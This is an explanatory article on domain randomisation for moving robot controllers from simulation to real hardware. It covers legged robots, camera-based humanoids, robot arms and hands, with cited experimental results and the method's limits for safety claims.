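# Domain randomisation for moving robot controllers from simulation to reality, and its limits for safety

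## Training a controller in simulation and the gap to the real robot

Domain randomisation trains robot controllers in simulation so that they also work on physical machines. Engineers train one controller in many simulated worlds, each with randomly chosen physics and appearance, in the hope that the real world will fall within the range of the simulated ones. The method is now routine for legged robots, and researchers also use it for drones and robot hands. A controller trained this way may work on the real robot and still be unsafe.

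### One walking robot

Training a robot in the real world is slow and hard on the hardware. An untrained robot falls constantly, someone has to stand it up again, and trials can't run faster than real time. In simulation, a fall does no damage and nobody has to reset the robot, and one graphics card can run thousands of copies at once.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. They ran 8,192 simulated copies of the robot for a total of 250 million steps, where each step is one decision by the controller. This took about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card. A single physical Go2 would have needed 58 days of non-stop walking to gather the same experience at 50 decisions a second, the rate at which the humanoid controller in *Multi-Gait Learning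 for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs on the real machine.

The learned controller is a policy, a function that maps what the robot has sensed to what it does next. For the Go2, the input is a list of 45 numbers, including the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of every joint, and the velocity that an operator commands with a joystick. The output is twelve target angles, one per joint. A simple feedback rule then converts the difference between each joint's target and actual angles into motor torque.

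Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error, using a reward that the simulator computes at every step. The reward is a number that goes up when the robot follows the commanded velocity and down for slips, falls and large torques. People choose these terms, which takes some skill. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that humanoid rewards often have more than twenty terms, and they use fewer than ten. Each attempt is called an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. For the Go2, an episode ends after 1,000 steps or at a fall, whichever comes first.

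The simulation also has its own settings, such as the mass of a leg segment or the friction between foot and floor. These are called the simulator parameters, and the whole set is usually written as ξ.

### Where simulator and robot differ

The reality gap is the set of differences between the simulator and the real world that change how a policy behaves. These differences are in physics, sensing, actuation and timing.

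Contact is usually the part of the physics that simulators get wrong, because they simplify it heavily to stay fast. Naik and colleagues trained one Go2 policy with friction fixed at 1.0 and another with friction drawn between 0.6 and 1.0, then tested both on a vinyl sheet wetted to imitate ice. The fixed-friction policy fell in three of ten trials and the other in none. On carpet the two were hard to tell apart. The vinyl result is in the expected direction but is weak evidence, because if the policies were equally prone to falling, all three falls would happen to the same policy about one time in five.

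*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a real depth camera's error changes with range, and how its image loses data in patterned patches at the edges of objects. Many simulators only add Gaussian noise of constant size, so a policy can learn to cope with that noise and still fail with a real camera.

Simulated motors tend to deliver the requested torque instantly and exactly. Real motors lag, their gears have play, and they can produce less torque when the battery voltage drops. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged robot's controller had significant trouble transferring from simulation until the team recorded the robot's joints in operation, trained a small neural network to predict torque from recent joint positions and velocities, and used that network as the simulator's motor model.

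In a simulator, a command usually takes effect immediately, but on a real robot it may arrive late or get lost, and the robot may freeze or jerk. *MorFiC* (2026) imitates this delay when training a four-legged robot by holding back each action for a random lag of up to six timesteps.

Some of these differences come from wrong parameter values, and a better value of ξ would fix them. Others are structural mismatches, which no parameter setting can remove. For example, real robot legs flex under load, but no choice of mass or friction will make a perfectly rigid simulated leg bend. Drawing parameters at random can therefore produce only conditions that the simulator is able to represent.

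Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from what they call the performance gap, the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return on the robot. A policy can perform well despite a large reality gap, so the simulator doesn't need to be perfect. But a small performance gap doesn't by itself mean a policy is good, because a policy that makes the robot fall immediately both in simulation and in reality has a performance gap of about zero.

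### How a policy comes to depend on simulator errors

Reinforcement learning makes actions that earned a high return more likely, and the return comes from the simulator. If an error in the contact model lets a simulated foot push off hard without slipping, training will reinforce that push as much as a realistic one, because the reward does not depend on whether the push would work on the real robot.

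The clearest small examples of this gap are thirty years old. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural-network controllers in simulation for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They used artificial evolution, which keeps and mutates the best scorers, for the job that reinforcement learning does now. With no noise in the simulator, one controller toured its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit. It then ran into things because the network ignored one side of the robot.

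Too much noise caused trouble as well. Another controller, evolved in simulation with twice the noise of the real sensors, had to drive towards a lamp. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both its light sensors read slightly too low to trigger forward motion, and only the extra noise in simulation pushed both readings over the threshold together. The real robot lacked that extra noise, so it jittered from side to side and barely advanced.

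In *PolySim* (2025), a humanoid policy trained with randomised parameters in one simulator, Isaac Gym, reproduced a recorded movement with 100% success in a second simulator, Genesis, but with 10% success in a third, MuJoCo. Training across Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis together raised the MuJoCo figure to 100%. Randomising the parameters of a single physics engine therefore did not cover the difference between engines, although this test used only one movement and simulators stood in for reality.

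### The objective and the training loop

For a policy π in a single simulated world ξ, the expected return is

J(π, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

summed to the end of the episode. Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number no greater than 1 that usually makes later rewards count a little less, and E averages over chance events such as the starting position. Ordinary training looks for the policy that maximises J(π, ξ) at one fixed ξ. Domain randomisation, in the formulation that Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give, looks for the policy that maximises the average over many worlds:

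maximise over π: E over ξ ~ μ of J(π, ξ)

The randomisation distribution μ is the probability distribution from which each world's parameters ξ are drawn. Training without randomisation is the special case where μ puts all its weight on a single ξ. Because the objective is an average over worlds, optimising it does not guarantee how the controller performs in any particular world inside the range.

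Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the training program estimates it by sampling. With the friction-randomised Go2 policy the loop runs like this:

1. For each simulated robot the program draws a ξ. Masses, lengths and the centre of mass come from uniform ranges around their default values, and friction comes from 0.6 to 1.0.
2. The robot starts on a flat floor with a velocity command. The policy receives its 45 numbers and returns twelve target angles. It has no direct reading of friction, so the same network has to serve for every floor.
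3. The simulator converts the angles to torques, advances the physics one step under that robot's own ξ, and computes the reward.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the robot falls or reaches 1,000 steps. It then starts a new episode with a new ξ.
5. At intervals the learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes the recorded experience of all the robots. It makes actions that led to better returns than expected more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far one update can move the policy.
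6. The updated policy goes back to step 2, until the total reaches 250 million steps.

Each episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the whole run contains at least about 250,000 episodes, each with its own draw of ξ. Researchers usually hold ξ constant within an episode, though Muratore and colleagues point out that this has no rigorous theoretical justification. The practical reason is that changing ξ at every step can create motion with no physical cause, as when simulated blocks in a stack are resized and so overlap or separate.

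Naik and colleagues then copied the finished policy to the physical robot and ran it without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. Seo and colleagues describe the usual process as a cycle in which engineers train a policy, deploy it, find a mismatch, correct the simulator and train again, which is why they consider it important to cut a training run to 15 minutes.

System identification estimates the simulator's parameters from measurements of the real robot, so that the simulator matches that robot as closely as possible. Domain randomisation instead trains the controller across a range of possible parameter values, without determining the true ones. Teams can combine the two methods by measuring first and then randomising around the estimates.

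Domain adaptation uses real-world data to change the model or its inputs, for example by translating camera images so that real and simulated scenes look alike. Basic domain randomisation needs no real data during training.

### Origins

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it almost certain that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Evolving controllers on real hardware was slow, and even a simple obstacle-avoider for the Khepera robot took 65 hours. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed a way to evolve controllers in simulation that would still work on real robots. Jakobi separated the few interactions between robot and surroundings that a behaviour needs from everything else a programmer has to invent to complete a simulated world. He varied the invented parts so much from trial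 to trial that no controller relying on them could score well consistently. He varied the necessary parts a little, enough to cover his own modelling errors.

Jakobi argued that a controller would work on the robot if it still scored reliably despite variation in the simulations, and that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete they are". This is the radical envelope of noise hypothesis, and he called the simple simulators it permits minimal simulations. The variation had to come between trials, because noise that is always present at the same level is itself something a controller can rely on, as the lamp-seeking Khepera had shown.

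His test was a T-shaped maze in which a Khepera robot passed a light on one side and had to turn to that side at the junction. The simulated maze was just two straight corridors with no junction, and the program moved the robot directly from one to the other. Near where the junction would have been, the simulated wall sensors behaved differently from one trial to the next. On the real robot, an evolved network turned the right way in all 60 runs. A second controller, for a robot with a camera, had to approach a triangle and ignore a square under flashing lights. It succeeded in 195 of 200 runs.

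These results are strong for simple tasks, but they depend on a designer who knew which interactions mattered. Jakobi also warned that with too much variation, no reliable controller would evolve. *Running Across the Reality Gap* reports a later success with an eight-legged walker. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jakobi found no need to vary that simulation and published no measurements from the real robot.

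Deep learning revived the approach between 2016 and 2018. Sadeghi and Levine, and then Tobin and colleagues, randomised what the robot sees, while Peng and colleagues and Tan and colleagues randomised the simulated physics. Muratore and colleagues distinguish the recent methods from the early ones by their direct manipulation of simulator parameters. The distinction isn't sharp, because Jakobi had already varied the width of his simulated corridors and the response of his simulated sensors.

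### Transfer, robustness and safety

Jakobi counted a controller as having crossed the reality gap if the robot then did what the controller had evolved to do. In the same sense, a policy "transfers" here if it does its task on the robot. A policy is robust if it keeps doing the task under stated variation, and a claim of robustness means little without a specified type and range of variation. A policy is safe if harm stays within a stated bound under stated conditions. If falls are the harm in question, "fewer than one fall in a thousand walks, on dry floors with slopes under ten degrees" would be a safety claim, and ten trials could not establish it.

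The Go2 experiments show that these claims are distinct. A policy trained without randomisation transferred to flat ground in an indoor imitation of the lunar surface, where it walked well. But the same policy fell in nine of ten trials when walking across the side of a slope. A policy trained on slopes either got across or stopped partway and stood still, failing at its task without falling. Naik and colleagues suggest it may have stopped because standing still had avoided the penalty for falling in simulation.

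The opposite combination, a controller that transfers well but is unsafe, is more worrying. None of these policies takes camera input, and the simulation in which they learned to walk contained no people. A Go2 that follows its commanded velocity perfectly on every surface its developers listed will still walk into a person standing in its path.

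## Randomising what the robot sees

To avoid a person, a robot first has to detect them, and many robots do this with a camera. Cameras add their own reality gap, because simulated rooms have clean surfaces and simple lighting, without the stains, reflections and clutter of real ones. A network trained in a single simulated room may learn to recognise the table by its exact shade of grey, and then miss a real table that is brown.

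Visual domain randomisation is meant to prevent this by changing how the simulated scene looks from one image to the next. The parameters ξ then describe colours, lights and cameras, sometimes along with masses and friction.

### What changes from image to image

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. For each training image, their program drew new values for:

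- the texture of every object, the table, the floor, the background and the robot, where each texture was a random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern
- the number of lights, their positions and directions, and the highlights they produce
- the camera's position, within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, its direction, by up to 0.1 radians (about six degrees), and its field of view, by up to 5%
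- the positions of the objects, including up to ten distractors that the network had to ignore
- the random noise on the pixels.

The renderer was a basic one, and nobody would mistake its images for photographs. The training objective shows why such images can still be useful. Write s for the object's true position, I(s, ξ) for the image that the simulator renders, and d(I) for the position that the network returns. Training looks for the network that solves

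minimise over d: E over s, ξ of ‖d(I(s, ξ)) − s‖²

which is the squared distance between the estimated and true positions, averaged over all the random scenes. The program draws the colours independently of s, so colour carries no information about where the object is. A network that relies on colour will have a larger average error than one that relies on the object's outline, which stays tied to its position in every image. Training therefore favours shape and geometry. If the program had always put red objects on the left, the network could have used redness as a shortcut.

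Jakobi's minimal simulations relied on the same argument. It concerns what is rewarded in training and doesn't establish what any particular network has learned. Tobin and colleagues' detectors provide some indirect support for it, since they had no information about the target's colour but could still find the target next to other objects of the same colour.

### Locating objects on a table

Tobin and colleagues used a modified VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network. It took a 224-by-224-pixel image and returned three coordinates. They trained a separate detector for each of eight simple solids, including a cone and a cube, and took 480 webcam pictures of the real objects. Each object was alone in a third of its pictures, among distractors in another third, and partly hidden in the rest.

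On real images, the detectors were accurate to about 1.5 cm on average. Their error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so most of the real error appeared in the move from simulation to reality. When the tetrahedron was partly hidden, its detector was off by 3.2 cm on average, with a spread of 5.8 cm, which suggests that a few estimates were very far out.

The team also retrained the model with one source of variation removed at a time. With all of them included, the average error was 1.3 cm for an object on its own and 1.8 cm for an object among distractors. Training without distractors raised the error among distractors to 7.2 cm. Training without camera variation raised the error for a lone object to 2.0 cm. Leaving out the pixel noise made almost no difference.

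Variety of texture mattered more than the number of images. Accuracy dropped considerably when 10,000 training images used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures, but with 1,000 sets, 1,000 images did about as well as 10,000. With enough simulated images, a network that started from random weights did nearly as well as one that started from weights trained on real photographs, though Tobin and colleagues had expected the pretrained weights to be necessary.

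For the final test, they passed the estimated positions to ordinary motion-planning software on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. However, they used two of their most consistently accurate detectors, so the result is a poor guide to how the other six would perform. The table height was also fixed, so the network only had to find a position on a flat surface.

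### Random images against realistic and real ones

In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues tried the method on a harder problem, finding cars in street photographs. They rendered 36 car models with random textures under one to twelve lights, then pasted them over random background photographs to make 100,000 images. Cones, trees, pedestrians and other shapes floated around the cars as distractors.

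The comparison was with Virtual KITTI, a set of 2,500 synthetic images designed to match KITTI, a collection of real street scenes. All the test photographs came from KITTI. The measure was average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms.

Two of the three detector designs scored higher with the random images than with the realistic ones (71.5 against 64.6, and 46.3 against 36.1). The most accurate design scored slightly higher with the realistic images (79.7 against 78.1). The random set was forty times larger, although *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* reports that the score levelled off after about 10,000 images when the network started from weights trained on photographs.

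Real training images were still much better than either. A detector trained only on 6,000 real images scored about 96. Training on random images first and then fine-tuning on the same 6,000 real images at a lower learning rate raised this to 98.5. All of these scores are probably slightly too high, because Tremblay and colleagues stopped each training run when its score on the test photographs stopped improving.

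They also removed parts of the randomisation, starting from a detector that scored 73.7. Keeping the lighting constant lowered the score the most, to 67.6. Removing the random textures from the cars lowered it to 69.0, and removing the distractors lowered it by about one point.

### From pixels to actions

The detectors above are perception networks, which return a position or a box around a car. A separate program uses this output to choose an action. A policy can instead map pixels directly to actions.

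Errors are harder to trace in a policy that maps pixels directly to actions than in a detector. Engineers can check a detector's estimate with a ruler before the robot moves, but if the policy turns the wrong way, they can't tell from its output whether it misjudged a distance or chose badly given the right distance. A policy's errors can also build up, unlike a detector's mistakes on separate photographs, because its actions move the camera and a bad action can lead to views that never came up in training.

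Slightly before Tobin and colleagues' work, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) presented an early example of such a policy in *CAD2RL*. It flew a small four-rotor drone through real corridors using one colour camera and no depth sensor. Each image was divided into a grid of 41 by 41 cells, each standing for a direction in which the drone could fly. The network estimated a return for every cell, and the drone flew towards the cell with the highest estimate. The reward was 1 when the drone was well clear of obstacles, smaller when it was close to one, and zero at a collision.

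During training, the program tried all 1,681 directions from each starting view, putting the drone back in the same place each time, which only a simulator can do. Textures, lighting and furniture varied at random across nine simulated corridors.

Sadeghi and Levine describe this as flight without a single real image. The flight training used none, but Tobin and colleagues point out that the network started from weights trained on photographs. The drone did better than the alternatives Sadeghi and Levine compared it with, but it still had some collisions in the real world.

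### Camera-driven humanoids

Since 2025, researchers have moved on from these experiments to a harder test, in which a humanoid walks and uses its hands while relying on its own cameras. Much of this work uses the Unitree G1.

Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a policy called DoorMan to open doors and walk through them. They first trained a teacher policy with privileged information, which is information from the simulator that the real robot can't sense directly, such as the door's exact position. A second policy then learned to imitate the teacher from colour images and joint sensors, and improved through trial and error. It succeeded on real doors 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert human operators and 60% for beginners, both controlling the same robot through a virtual-reality headset.

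The simulator changed the material of a surface in the scene about once a second, even during an attempt. This doesn't disturb the door's motion, whereas changing the physics partway through would.

Xue and colleagues also retrained the policy with less visual variation. The table gives success rates in percent on doors new to the policy, over 120 trials for each training condition.

| Appearance during training | Push door with lever | Pull door with lever | Push bar |
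|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey, no randomisation | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Solid colours, varied lighting | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| All textures, fixed lighting | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| 10% of textures, varied lighting | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| All textures, varied lighting | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 |

These trials were probably simulated, since the best figures match the policy's success rates during simulated training. The solid-colour version, which resembles the 2017 approach, scored 15 to 18 points lower than the full version. Tremblay and colleagues had argued that giving up realism was an advantage, partly because crude images take little work to make. Modern graphics hardware has weakened that argument, and DoorMan's training uses realistic materials and randomises them.

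Many of the same researchers built a second system, described in *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025). It had a G1 walk back and forth between two tables, putting down one object and picking up another each time. The robot succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive real trials, while an expert operator succeeded every time and a beginner 73% of the time. Training without any visual randomisation cut the policy's success rate in simulation by 35%.

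In *VLK* (2026), removing visual randomisation from training reduced a walking humanoid's success rate from 90% to 41%. Randomising only the lighting recovered most of the loss, giving 87%, while randomising only the camera gave 48%.

Both comparisons are partly circular because the researchers tested every policy in simulated scenes with randomised lights and cameras, the conditions in which the randomised policies had trained. The tests therefore don't measure how much the variation helps with a real camera. Direct comparisons on hardware are more useful. In *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025), a real low-cost robot arm grasped a cube more reliably when its policy had trained with random camera positions, lighting and object colours. That training also varied the height of the table, so the improvement may not come only from the visual changes.

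*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the rooms as well as their surfaces. A scripted controller with privileged information fetched bowls in more than 150,000 simulated indoor scenes, each with its own layout, textures, lights and slight changes to the robot's head and wrist cameras. These demonstrations totalled about 650 hours, and a policy learned to imitate them from the camera images and joint sensors. Reinforcement learning then improved the policy, with a reward of 1 for a successful fetch and 0 otherwise.

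The researchers ran the policy zero-shot on a real G1, in rooms it had never seen. The robot walked to the bowl and picked it up in 22 of 30 trials (73.3%), compared with 83 of 100 in simulation. With so few real trials, the true drop could be anything from nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

Rayyan and colleagues give no breakdown of the eight failures. A breakdown would be important for judging safety, because a harmless miss and a collision with the table both count as one failure. The only kind of failure they describe is from the policy before reinforcement learning, which missed because it started to grasp when the bowl was nearby but still too far away. The script had switched from walking to grasping according to an internal counter that the policy had no access to, so the policy had to infer the right moment from a single pair of images. Reinforcement learning raised the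 number of real-world successes from 17 to 22 out of 30. But even when the robot started within reach of the bowl, the final policy failed in 5 of 22 trials.

The policy's transfer depended on its image encoder as well as on varied scenes. The encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of useful features, was DINOv3 with its weights kept fixed. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced it with another encoder, SigLIP, before reinforcement learning, success fell from 67% to 42% in simulation and from 17 of 30 trials to 0 of 10 on the real robot. They attribute the difference to DINOv3 representing geometry better. DINOv3 had learned from real photographs, so their claim to use no real-world data applies only to the robot's training.

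In the 2018 paper *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, freezing the weights of the layers that had learned from photographs lowered the best detector's score from 78.1 to 66.4. Encoders have changed a great deal since then, and the two tasks are very different, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

FetchMan's success rate also applies only to bowls. A version that could fetch many kinds of object succeeded 62% of the time in simulation and was noticeably less reliable than the bowl policy on the real robot.

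### Blur, camera placement and too much variation

Visual effects that the renderer doesn't model are structural mismatches, and walking robots run into them often. Each footstep shakes the camera and smears the image along the direction of movement. The camera also adjusts its colour balance as the scene changes. For DoorMan, Xue and colleagues turned on simulated motion blur and automatic white balance, which they describe as essential. VIRAL's training used a simpler random blur that spreads in every direction, which only roughly approximates the smear from a footstep.

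Images can also be out of date when the policy receives them. In *GeoLoco* (2026), a humanoid's camera supplies ten images a second while the controller makes fifty decisions a second. The training program therefore delays the visual input by a random amount of up to 100 milliseconds, the time the controller takes to make five decisions.

If a camera points 0.1 radians lower than the policy assumes, an object one metre away appears about 10 cm from its true position, and a robot hand would probably miss it. For VIRAL, Xue and colleagues found that the camera sits slightly differently on each G1 and can drift over time. They adjusted the simulated camera until its images lined up with real ones, then varied its position by up to 5 cm and its angle by up to 0.1 radians around that setting. If a collision knocks the camera further than that, the policy is working outside the range it trained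 on.

A wider range would cover larger knocks, but it can reduce accuracy. Under the squared-error objective, the best possible network returns the average of all the positions that could have produced the image. The more the camera's tilt can vary, the more positions fit the same image, and the larger the error that remains even after perfect training. The edge of the table or the robot's own arm can help reveal the tilt when they are in view. Randomising colours also reduces accuracy when colour matters to the task. For example, a fruit-picking policy trained on randomly coloured tomatoes cannot learn that the ripe ones are red.

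There is less evidence that teams have randomised too much in practice. Using all of the available textures instead of a tenth of them raised DoorMan's success rates by three to eight points, and halving Tremblay and colleagues' set of 8,000 textures lowered their detector's score by about two points. The clearest sign of harm comes from their comparison with Virtual KITTI, where training on randomised images led to more false alarms than training on realistic ones at settings where a detector finds nearly every car. Tremblay and colleagues suspect that the random placement of the cars caused this. Real parked cars stand in rows, so one parked car makes another beside it more likely, and a network can't learn this from cars scattered at random.

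## Randomising physics, motors and timing

A robot that locates an object correctly can still knock it over if its arm is heavier or its motors are slower than in the simulation. To prepare a policy for such differences, engineers also randomise the parameters that govern motion, such as masses, friction, motor strength and delay.

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, describe a failure without this preparation. A pendulum is hinged to a motorised cart on a short track, and the policy has to swing the pendulum upright by driving the cart back and forth. A policy trained with fixed parameters and no noise managed this in simulation. On the real cart, it switched the motor voltage from almost −10 to almost +10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds, the cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke after about two seconds.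 Xu and Tran suspect that sensor noise and errors in their model caused the failure.

A later policy, trained with randomised parameters, swung the pendulum high enough in every experiment. Randomisation was only part of the reason, because Xu and Tran also smoothed the policy's commands with a filter, which they call critical for protecting the equipment. Randomisation isn't always necessary. A separate policy that only had to keep the pendulum balanced worked on the real cart after training in a single accurate simulation.

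### One draw per episode or one per step

Masses, friction, joint damping and motor strength change slowly in reality, if at all, so training programs usually keep them constant within an episode. Joint damping is a resistance that grows with the joint's speed. Motor strength enters through the feedback rule that converts a target angle into torque:

τ = k_p(q* − q) − k_d q̇

Here q* is the target angle, q the actual angle and q̇ the joint's speed. Scaling the gains k_p and k_d makes the same command produce a stronger or weaker response.

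When a value such as a simulated object's mass stays fixed, its effects are consistent, and a policy with a memory of its recent actions can adjust to them. A policy that receives only the current readings has to act in one way that works tolerably with both heavy and light objects. If the mass changed at every step, its effects would largely average out, and a policy would gain little from estimating it.

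Sensor errors come in both forms. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a robot hand at OpenAI to turn a block. Their program added two random errors to the block's measured position, one with a standard deviation of 5 mm, drawn once per episode, and another of 1 mm, drawn afresh at every step. If the block lies still and the policy averages n readings, the standard deviation of the remaining error is

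√(5² + 1²/n) mm

Averaging 25 readings, taken over two seconds, reduces the error caused by step-by-step noise from 1 mm to 0.2 mm, but an offset that lasts the whole episode stays at 5 mm. Training with step-by-step noise therefore favours a policy that smooths its readings, while training with a lasting offset favours a grip that still holds when the block is 5 mm from its measured position.

Delays can also vary both from step to step and from episode to episode. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) simulates each action as lasting 40 milliseconds plus a random extra time drawn at every step. The average extra time, between 1 and 8 milliseconds, is drawn once per episode, so the policy trains with steady timing in some episodes and erratic timing in others. For the robot hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave each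 motor a 50% chance of running 80 milliseconds late for the whole episode.

The simulator pushes the robot at random times during an episode. The pushes force it into postures it would rarely reach on its own, which trains the policy to recover from them.

Some programs draw physical properties less often than once per episode. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) created 30 versions of a four-legged robot with different masses and joint positions, and trained one policy on all of them.

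### Ranges for a four-legged robot

LeggedGym-Ex is a software package for training legged robots in simulation. The table shows the ranges that its *Domain Randomization Tuning Guide* suggests for a robot the size of the Unitree Go2, whose weight the guide gives as about 15 kg.

| Quantity | Suggested range | Real variation it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Floor friction | 0.5 to 1.25 | Different floor surfaces |
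| Body mass | 1 kg lighter to 1 kg heavier | Batteries, payloads, errors in the model |
| Centre of mass | 1 cm either way on each axis | Cables and parts not exactly where the model has them |
| Motor gains | 0.8 to 1.2 times the normal value | Motors that respond more weakly or strongly than expected |
| Command delay | 0 to 60 milliseconds | Communication, computing and motor response |
| Joint friction | 0 to 0.1 N·m | Rubbing inside the joint |
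| Joint damping | 0 to 1 N·m per rad/s | Resistance that grows with speed |
| Pushes | Up to 1 m/s, every 15 seconds | Bumps and collisions |

A friction value of 0.5 means that a foot slips once the sideways force on it exceeds half the force pressing it down. The guide gives a value of about 0.2 for polished floors, which is below the suggested range. It advises widening the range to 0.2–1.7 for a robot that will walk on many surfaces. Training on the narrower range does not expose a policy to friction as low as a polished floor's.

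One kilogram is about 7% of the mass of a 15 kg robot. Moving that robot's centre of mass by 1 cm creates a tipping torque of about 1.5 N·m that the legs have to counter all the time. Delay matters because the policy bases its correction on an old posture. If the body is tipping at one radian per second, it tips a further 3.4 degrees during a 60-millisecond delay. A push gives the body a sudden horizontal velocity, and the policy has to place the robot's feet quickly enough to keep it upright.

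By default, LeggedGym-Ex does not vary gains, delay or joint properties. Its guide warns that varying gains or delay makes training considerably harder, and recommends measuring joint properties on the real robot before choosing their ranges. The guide ranks friction, mass and pushes as the most important quantities to vary, but reports no experiments to support the ranking. Tests on a real robot arm suggest that leaving out delay can significantly hurt performance.

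### Pushing a puck with a robot arm

Peng and colleagues trained a policy for a seven-joint Fetch arm to push a puck across a table to within 7 cm (roughly the puck's radius) of a target. They varied 95 parameters, many over wide ranges. The mass of each arm segment ran from a quarter to four times its default, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5. They also varied the puck's mass, the table's height and the controller's gains. They chose not to calibrate the simulator carefully, and the real and simulated arms moved in visibly different ways when given the same commands.

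Their main policy was recurrent, meaning that it carried a memory from step to step. It succeeded in 91% of simulated trials and in 25 of 28 real ones. A policy without memory succeeded in 8 of 12 real trials, and one that received the last eight readings and actions succeeded in 14 of 20. These differences are too small, over so few trials, to rank the designs with confidence. The effect of randomisation is much clearer, because a memoryless policy trained without it failed all ten of its real trials.

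The team then trained the recurrent policy with one source of variation removed at a time. The policy succeeded in only 5 of 17 real trials when trained with a fixed time between actions, and in 3 of 12 when trained without sensor noise. It succeeded in 13 of 27 when trained with the puck's friction fixed, and in 14 of 22 with the masses of the arm segments fixed. Timing and sensor noise seem to have mattered more than mass on this arm, but it moved a light puck at moderate speed, and mass may matter more for a robot that has to keep its balance.

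As a final test, Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps under the puck, which reduced its friction and made the contact less regular. The success rate was 91%, about the same as before. The change in friction was probably well inside the fifty-fold range used in training, but the simulator did not represent the packet's shifting contents.

### Turning a block in a robot hand

The OpenAI experiments used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. The policy had to turn a block in the palm to a target orientation, and it received a new target once the block was within about 23 degrees of the current one. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The score was the number of targets reached.

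Andrychowicz and colleagues measured the hand's properties and then randomised around those values, so their ranges were narrower than those for the puck. They varied friction by 30% either way and masses by 50%. They also added effects that the basic simulator left out, which they called unmodelled effects. These included slack in the joints, delayed and inexact commands, brief losses of the tracking signal and small random forces on the block.

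They trained five policies to find out which additions mattered, and ran each ten times on the same hand. They alternated between policies so that wear on the hand would not favour any of them.

| Training conditions | Median targets in a row | Range over ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisation | 13 | 1 to 50 |
| Without sensor noise | 8.5 | 1 to 45 |
| Without varied physics | 2 | 1 to 7 |
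| Without unmodelled effects | 2 | 0 to 16 |
| No randomisation | 0 | 0 to 6 |

Leaving out the unmodelled effects hurt performance as much as leaving out all the variation in mass, friction and other physical parameters. But the experiment removed these effects as a group, so it can't show whether slack, delay or something else was responsible. Each row also describes a single trained policy, and another training run might have given a different result.

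The drop from 13 to 8.5 without sensor noise could be chance. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute the small effect to their accurate motion-tracking system. When they estimated the block's position from cameras instead, removing sensor noise from training lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Peng and colleagues saw a large effect even though they tracked the puck with the same make of motion tracker. One possible reason is that their policy also used the arm's joint angles and speeds, while the hand's policy received no joint readings because its joint sensors were noisy and hard to model.

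With randomisation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the same performance in simulation that it reached in about three years without it. This increased training time on OpenAI's computers from one and a half hours to 50. A large gap between simulation and reality also remained. The fully randomised policy reached the maximum of 50 targets in at least half of its simulated trials, but one of its ten trials on the real hand ended after a single target.

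Robot hands and training methods have changed since then, but the randomisation method is still much the same. *DeXtreme* (2022) used the same kind of score for a hand that worked in an open laboratory, whereas OpenAI's had stood in a cage surrounded by tracking cameras. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) adopts the DeXtreme task as a simulated test and varies sensor noise, delays and physical properties, with a program that widens the ranges as the policy improves.

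### What no parameter value can reproduce

Some of the hand's failures came from structural differences between the real hand and the simulated one. For example, the block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole, which the simulated hand didn't have.

A simulated leg with a rigid foot shows why wider ranges don't help. In a common contact model, the foot grips the floor as long as

F_sideways ≤ μ F_down

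where μ is the friction value. Raising or lowering μ changes how hard the leg can push before the foot slips. It changes nothing inside the leg.

The gears in a real leg have small gaps between their teeth, called backlash. Suppose the gap amounts to one degree at the joint and the motor crosses it at 50 degrees per second when it reverses. The motor then turns for 20 milliseconds without applying torque to the joint, until the teeth meet with a knock. That is the full interval between decisions for a controller that makes 50 a second. In the simulator, the torque arrives immediately, whatever the value of μ. More damping could make the simulated joint equally sluggish on average, but it would slow every movement, while backlash interferes only when the motor reverses.

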